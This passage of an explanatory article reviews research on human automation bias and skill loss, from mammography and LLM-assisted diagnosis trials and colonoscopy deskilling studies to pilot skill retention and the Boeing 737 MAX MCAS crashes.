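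Most of this was not automation bias. The doctor's first mistake was a slip. When the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed the alerts, they trusted the automation too little, because it had given them so many warnings that did not matter.

The nurse's mistake was much closer to a commission error, made despite the plain contrary evidence of 38½ tablets. The scanner correctly showed that the tablets matched the order, but the nurse needed to know whether the order was right. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, written for hospital safety staff, lists as one cause of automation bias that people may put in less effort, or give up responsibility, when an automated system is performing the same function. The scanner was not performing the same function here, though it was easy to assume that it was.

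### Wrong marks on mammograms

Radiology has the longest record of experiments on computer advice in medicine. The software tested before 2025 is now outdated, but the readers were real clinicians, and nobody has shown that clinicians now respond to such advice differently.

In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the program's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen many cancers that the program got wrong. Readers with the program found 21% of the cancers that it left unmarked, compared with 46% for readers without it.

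This is an omission error in the strict sense, since the program gave no advice about those cancers. The two groups took part in separate studies instead of one randomized trial, so differences between the readers could explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is large and in the direction one would expect from the cockpit experiments.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. In fact the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

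| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group lost nearly 37 percentage points. Other evidence on experience is mixed. PSQH notes that clinicians tend to rely less on technology when they are confident in their own decisions, but that they can come to doubt their instincts as they grow more familiar with the technology.

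The table compares radiologists' accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with correct ones, but doesn't show their accuracy with no suggestion. Part of each drop may therefore be the loss of useful help. A radiologist who would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone would have done better than that with correct suggestions and worse with wrong ones, and only the fall below 60% is harm.

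A randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure clinicians unaided. It gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, some with suggestions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and about 11 points lower with the biased model. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting the areas behind the model's prediction, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its survey of such trials that these explanations did not eliminate the effect. The drop was much smaller than those in the Dratsch study, probably in part because the baselines differed, though the tasks were also different.

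### Wrong advice from language models

Clinicians now also consult large language models, AI systems that write text in reply to questions, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Hospitals generally rely on the clinician to review what the model writes, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, says human review is not always effective and consistent.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested that assumption with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the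 cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The two groups' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the harm was confined to those three, the adjusted loss on them was about 28 points. The loss was presumably larger among physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial had no unaided group, so, like the Dratsch study, it cannot separate the harm from bad advice from the loss of good advice.

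Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce the problem in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

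The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new information, so the gain may have come from that information rather than from greater care. Other models may also detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that a model made, since models may share some of their mistakes.

### When the model makes its own mistakes

Two studies from 2026 used the AI's own errors instead of planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources. After judging whether each source supported that answer, they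 could change their own. The assistant got about one question in eight wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. What they did depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the assistant:

| Situation | What the physician did | Supporting source | No supporting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, assistant right | Adopted the assistant's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
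| Physician right at first, assistant wrong | Kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which wrong answers came with convincing sources. Questions on which a textbook seems to back the wrong answer may simply be harder. The pattern is still striking because it is hard to call bias in the usual sense. A physician who reads a source, thinks it supports the other answer and switches is weighing evidence. Mosier's pilots ignored instruments that could have corrected them. These physicians did check the sources, but the assistant whose answer they were judging had chosen them.

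The second study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), tested an AI model that reads images of lung tissue. Its trial was large enough to include a number of errors that occurred naturally. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one.

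In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Only 12 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, so 78% is not the rate at which pathologists followed bad advice. People often misdiagnose the same cases a model does, so agreement with a wrong answer is not enough to show automation bias.

The pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12 of the 120 cases, but they had few correct diagnoses to lose. Without the model, they could have been right in at most 39 cases: the 12 they changed, the 26 in which their final diagnosis was correct, and one other. They therefore gave up at least 31% of their correct diagnoses. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of 48 comparable decisions, or 35%. Some of the pathologists' changes may have had nothing to do with the model, since people who read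 the same slide twice do not always reach the same diagnosis. Even so, the two studies suggest that when a clinician is right and the machine is wrong, the clinician gives up the right answer about a third of the time.

Clinicians also reject good advice. The dermatology physicians failed to adopt a correct answer in 36% of the cases where they had been wrong. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A doctor who learned to distrust all of the model's advice would abandon fewer right answers but also correct fewer mistakes.

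### Do explanations help?

Clinicians might be better at spotting a model's errors if they could see why it gave its answer. Highlighted images did not protect them in the Jabbour study. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians reading radiology cases were better able to find and correct a model's mistakes when it set out its reasoning for a diagnosis in writing.

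These findings may be compatible. A doctor can compare the claims in a written argument with the patient's record, but can't easily call a highlighted area true or false, because it shows which part of an image influenced a prediction. The sources in the dermatology study could also be checked, but they helped when the assistant was right and did harm when it was wrong. An explanation is useful to a reviewer to the extent that it looks worse when the answer is wrong.

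More reasoning from a model does not always undo the effect of its biased answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's list of possibilities, while specialists did not improve. Biased model answers eliminated much of the gain, and asking the model for further analysis did not restore it.

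People are also poor judges of their own reliance. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups reported being influenced more by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped. The study had no comparison group, so some students might have changed their rankings on a second look even without the chatbot.

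Attitudes toward AI are not a good predictor of automation bias either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them, regardless of whether they considered the AI reliable or what they thought of AI in general. This is worse than a single commission error, because the physicians could have learned from the results they saw that the classification was wrong.

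### Errors on demand

The largest weakness of this evidence is that researchers plant errors far more often than errors occur in practice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the Dratsch study. By comparison, the lung model was wrong in 2.3% of cases.

Researchers have a practical reason for this. If 44 physicians diagnose six cases each, they make 264 diagnoses. At the lung model's error rate, about six of those would involve wrong advice, which is too few to draw conclusions from. The lung trial needed more than 5,000 assisted diagnoses to collect 120 errors, and at most 39 of those could have been cases where a pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis.

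Planting many errors inflates the total harm. In the first Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points after adjustment, or about 37 points on the three flawed cases if the other three were unaffected. If 2.3% of cases contained errors instead of half, the same reaction would lower the overall share by about 0.8 points. That drop would be too small to detect in a trial of this size, but it would mean roughly 840 more wrong first diagnoses per 100,000 cases than with error-free advice.

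Doctors would probably react differently to wrong recommendations if these were rarer. Bahner and colleagues found that people become more careful after seeing an aid fail. A doctor who meets three bad recommendations in 75 minutes may well become suspicious, while one who meets the first after months of sound advice may not. If so, the experiments understate how readily people accept any single wrong answer, even though they exaggerate how often wrong answers occur.

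Other features of the experiments could make the measured effect larger or smaller. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized trials have used fixed written cases. A doctor with a written case cannot examine the patient again, order another test or wait until the next day, which are all chances to discover a mistake in real practice. But trial participants know that someone will score their answers, have no other patients waiting and can take more care than a busy clinic allows. Researchers also choose which errors to plant, and an obvious error will mislead fewer people than a plausible one.

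## Loss of awareness and skill after long reliance

Most experiments on complacency and automation bias lasted no more than a few hours. Pilots and doctors may use the same automation for years, and in that time they can lose awareness and skill as well as the habit of checking it.

Complacent people don't look at what the system is doing. People who are "out of the loop" may be looking, but they no longer know the system's state. People with skill loss may understand the situation but be unable to do the task by hand, and those who trained with the automation from the start may never have learned how.

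In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out that complacency and automation bias disappear once the automation is off, because there is nothing left to rely on. A lost skill does not come back so easily. In principle, then, one can tell these problems apart by switching the automation off, telling the person, and seeing whether their performance recovers.

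| Problem | What the person lacks | Likely performance with the automation off |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Attention to the automation | Normal at once |
| Out of the loop | Knowledge of the current situation | Poor until they catch up |
| Skill loss | An ability they used to have | Poor until they practise again |
| Skill never acquired | An ability they never had | Poor until they learn it |

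Accidents tend to combine poor monitoring with not knowing what the automation is doing. The crew of Asiana flight 214 checked their airspeed too little and did not know that the autothrottle was in hold mode.

### Out of the loop

People who do a job by hand keep track of it as they work, because each step depends on the result of the last, but people who watch a machine do it have to make a separate effort. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the consequences in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task and an expert system, an early type of program that gives advice. When the program failed, people who had understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working out answers to passively receiving them.

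Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by how much of the job the automation did, from gathering and analysing information up to choosing an action and carrying it out. The more the automation did, the better people performed while it worked, and their workload tended to fall. But they knew less about the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

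Whether more automation is worthwhile therefore depends on how often it fails, and an airline or hospital cannot learn that from a meta-analysis of experiments. Short experiments also do not show how a person's skills change over a career.

### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for that kind of loss by having 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to Macnamara and colleagues, the pilots had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft.

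The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, but they had largely kept these skills. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The loss of these thinking skills may therefore depend partly on how pilots use the attention that automation frees.

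Casner and colleagues had no measurements from earlier in these pilots' careers, so their study can't show how much of the weakness was due to decline. Hand-eye skills may not last. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings and so get less practice, did worse than short-haul pilots.

Accounting offers a clearer case of forgetting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

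Macnamara and colleagues predicted that AI would erode skills more than older automation, because people generally lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones when they stop using them, and AI takes over more of the thinking than an autopilot does. They also expected experts not to notice the loss, since a surgeon whose AI-assisted operations keep going well has no reason to suspect a problem. In 2024 they knew of no research on whether AI assistants affect their users' skills.

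### The colonoscopy study

A study from Poland provided some the following year. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, often to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

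Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a randomized trial. During the trial, doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

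Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed it.

The study was an observational before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period could have affected the result. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors with a heavier workload may have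 had less time or been more tired. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could not fully check this, because they had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations.

The results with AI switched on make these explanations harder to dismiss. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises the rate by about 8 points. A heavier workload or lower-risk patients would reduce detection both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill for which the AI only partly compensated, and the study can't distinguish between these causes.

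The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male endoscopists' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which may partly be regression to the mean. That would not explain why rates at the other two centres also fell, by about one and four points.

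Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022) fits that suggestion, because doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when they had AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) took this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Doctors who kept that habit on days without AI would find fewer adenomas even if they could still recognise them as well as before.

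Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

### Later studies

If the doctors had only changed their habits, their detection might recover once they stopped using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined this. In Norway, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

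| Endoscopists | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Detection by the experienced Norwegians barely changed. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the study is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one but can't exclude a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

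The evidence from Japan fits that explanation less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, AI remained in use throughout, but detection without it did not decline. Doctors who began with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate, and the rate of those who began below 25% did not change significantly.

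Over three years, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the findings reassuring but notes that the study had no beginner group and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

One group reports a gain in a related skill, judging by eye what type of polyp the camera is showing. In *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time With Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) compared diagnoses made with and without AI at one centre between 2021 and 2025. They suggest that doctors can learn from the AI's immediate feedback. Doctors may learn more from software that comments on their judgement than from software that points out where to look, but these studies did not compare the two.

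### Trainees who never learn

Ong and colleagues consider "never skilling" a more fundamental concern than skill loss for young clinicians, and also mention "mis-skilling". *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem "upskilling inhibition". Never skilling is easy to overlook because a trainee with a good assistant performs well, and nobody finds out how much the trainee has learned until the assistant is unavailable.

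The less experienced Norwegians did better with AI and showed no significant change from their starting rate after it was removed. That is mildly reassuring, but they were not beginners. Each had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The last phase also came about 17 months after the first on average, and they might have improved more in that time without AI, which only a comparison group trained without it could show. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

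Randomized trials have not shown whether doctors lose skill after relying on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis, found that these doctors detect more adenomas while using AI, but none of its trials tested them afterwards without it.

A trial in software engineering did test people afterwards. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and gave half of them an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it. However, learning less from one task does not prove that someone will be less skilled after years of work.

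### Does skill loss harm patients?

Whether AI use harms patients overall depends on how much skill doctors lose, how often they have to manage without AI, how often the AI is wrong and how much it helps the rest of the time. Even if the Polish fall was a real loss of skill, it is not enough on its own to show that AI use harms patients.

Suppose that using AI lowers a doctor's unaided detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, and that the rate with AI is 36.5%, 8.1 points above the original, as the randomized trials would suggest. If the AI is unavailable for 2% of examinations, the average rate is 36.2%. That is much higher than before AI, even though the rate during outages is six points lower. The average drops below 28.4% only if doctors work without AI in more than 57% of examinations.

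The gain may be smaller in ordinary practice. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study that supplied AI devices to randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without them. This gain of 4.9 points relative to the facilities without devices would lower the break-even point to about 45%.

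Budzyń and colleagues suspected that AI might look better than it is in the randomized trials because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill by using it. In the Veterans study, however, the comparison facilities did not have the devices, and AI still improved detection.

At the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, so by this measure patients did worse even when AI was available. The drop is a harm of AI only if AI caused it.

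Lost skill can also matter while the AI is running, if the AI overlooks something. In the Veterans study, the devices did not change detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Doctors who search less because they expect the software to mark everything could miss more of these lesions. The Polish researchers left them out of their detection rate, so their figures do not show whether this happened.

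The Japanese data may contain a warning of this kind. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that examinations without AI found more large adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The writers suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, the two groups of patients may have differed despite the matching, since a cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp.

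It's also uncertain how changes in detection affect cancer rates. In Poland, doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination before and after AI was introduced. These adenomas are the most concerning, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction.

The evidence that AI prevents cancer is also indirect. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of US health records that found interval cancers, those found between one colonoscopy and the next scheduled one, were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. The analysis compares different periods, so it has the same weakness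 as the Polish study.

### Skills that people may no longer need

Not every skill is worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

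van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, make a similar argument. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame for polyps can spend more on showing the camera the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, for instance through regular practice without it.

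In Chehade's example, the old skill became less necessary because the new techniques could handle the emergencies that had required it. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people could stop maintaining a skill if AI became nearly perfect at the task in nearly all circumstances. But in 2024 they expected that medicine would still need human experts for new viruses and unusual injuries.

The answer may also differ between parts of the same job. Polyp-detection software can mark only what the camera shows, and Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current devices do not warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel wall out of view. Doctors would therefore still have to bring polyps into view even if they no longer had to spot them.

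## One sensor in control: the Boeing 737 MAX

The harm that a lapse in attention, judgement or skill can do depends partly on the machine, especially on how many of its parts have to fail before a person is the only protection left. On each of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a wrong reading from one sensor was enough to set off an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Like the autothrottle on flight 1951, that system was conventional automation, not AI.

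A single point of failure can be a sensor, a computer, a wire or a piece of software. To test for one, an engineer assumes that one component has failed while everything else works, and asks whether that failure alone defeats a safety function or causes harm. The answer can depend on the kind of failure. On flight 1951, the left altimeter was a single point of failure for a wrong height labelled "normal", but not for faults that its computer detected.

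A sensor that fails once in a century is a single point of failure if nothing else protects the aircraft when it does. A more reliable sensor would make an accident rarer, but one fault would still be enough to cause it. Cabin reading lamps can fail every month without endangering anyone, so they are not single points of failure, even though they are unreliable.

Both MAX crashes began with a fault in the same kind of sensor, but the faults had different causes. On the first aircraft, someone had miscalibrated the sensor during a repair. On the second, the NTSB found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor. Better repairs would not have prevented the second fault, but comparing the sensor with the one on the other side of the nose would have exposed both.

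### The single-failure rule

Regulators can't demand that nothing on an aircraft ever fails. They ask manufacturers to rate each failure condition by its effect and to show that the worse ones are rarer. US and European guidance generally uses four classes, with roughly these ceilings:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
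| Major | Less control, less redundancy or a clearly higher workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure seems.

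The probability target would be hard to trust by itself, because a rate of one failure in a billion hours is too low to measure. To be 95% confident of it from testing, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is a thousand units running day and night for more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts, and they can leave something out, as they did for flight 1951's altimeter. The single-failure rule gives some protection when the calculation is wrong.

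If one dangerously wrong reading can cause a crash, a sensor that gives one every 100,000 flight hours would fail 10,000 times too often to meet the target of one in a billion. The previous generation of 737 had flown more than 170 million hours, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020). One such sensor on each aircraft would have produced about 1,700 dangerous readings in that time, while sensors that met the target would probably have produced none.

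On paper, adding a second sensor makes the failure rate ten times better than the target. If both sensors have to fail in the same hour, and their failures are independent, the rate is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or one in ten billion. However, a failure that nobody notices leaves the aircraft flying on one good sensor. If mechanics check the sensors only every ten hours, the rate of double failure rises to about one in a billion, which leaves no margin. Independence is also a big assumption, because a single cause can make both sensors wrong at once.

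### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the 737 before it, and they sit higher and farther forward. When the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, the engines tend to push the nose up. In a few situations outside normal flying, such as close to a stall, this would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing addressed the problem partly with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

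MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that tilts to raise or lower the nose. Pilots trim the airplane by adjusting the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down, which made the column feel heavier to a pilot pulling back. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up.

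Boeing originally needed MCAS at moderately high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect and so has to move farther, by up to 2.5 degrees per MCAS command.

### From the vane to the tail

The MAX has a vane on each side of its nose that turns with the airflow and measures the angle of attack. An air data unit read the position of one vane and passed the angle to a flight control computer. If the angle exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, the computer activated the stabilizer's motor to lower the nose. The motor turned the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.

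The air data unit could detect a fault in the sensor's electrical circuit, such as a broken wire, but not a bent vane or a bad calibration. In those cases it sent out the wrong angle labelled "valid". The altimeter computer on flight 1951 had similarly labelled a reading of minus eight feet "normal". The MAX had a second vane that could have exposed the error, but MCAS relied on one vane at a time and did not compare them.

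A false reading also defeated the mechanism meant to end each MCAS activation. When the angle of attack really is high, lowering the nose reduces it, the reading falls below the threshold, and MCAS returns the stabilizer to where it was. But if the sensor error was large enough, the reading stayed above the threshold whatever the aircraft did.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but using the switches also reset it. Five seconds after the pilot let go, if the reading was still high, MCAS issued another command. Each command moved the stabilizer further, regardless of where it already was. If MCAS moved the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilot trimmed back by 2, that left it half a degree out of place. After five rounds, it would be 2.5 degrees out of place.

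Pulling on the column moves only the elevator, the hinged rear edge of the stabilizer. According to the FAA, repeated MCAS commands could move the stabilizer so far out of position that the crew could not compensate with the elevator alone.

### Lion Air flight 610

The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, had fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor without discovering that it was miscalibrated. On that flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued for the rest of the flight.

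Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and this happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When the captain reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately. The crew disconnected it again and adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

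After landing, the captain told an engineer about alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The defect entry was incomplete and the fault remained, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators.

On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, operating as flight 610. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that, according to the flight recorder, the left vane again read about 20 degrees too high and the stick shaker started at take-off. The captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the controller could see.

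After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating for almost two minutes. The crew did not know about MCAS, so they had no reason to connect the flaps with the nose-down movements, and they raised the flaps again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew kept trimming against it but did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

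Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told crews to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there. The agency had concluded from the flight before the accident that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could handle it with existing procedures. That one success was weak evidence, because the only other crew known to have faced the fault had just lost the aircraft.

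### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right vane's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit differed.

When the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after the movement stopped, the captain began trimming the nose back up, but corrected only part of the movement. Five seconds after the captain stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. The captain countered all of the second movement but not the rest of the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

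The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim, which was the easiest way to correct the stabilizer's position. The crew therefore had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. Pilots can move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but this takes more effort at high speed. The FAA was concerned about the force needed to turn the wheel and required new tests of it before the MAX returned to service.

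About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

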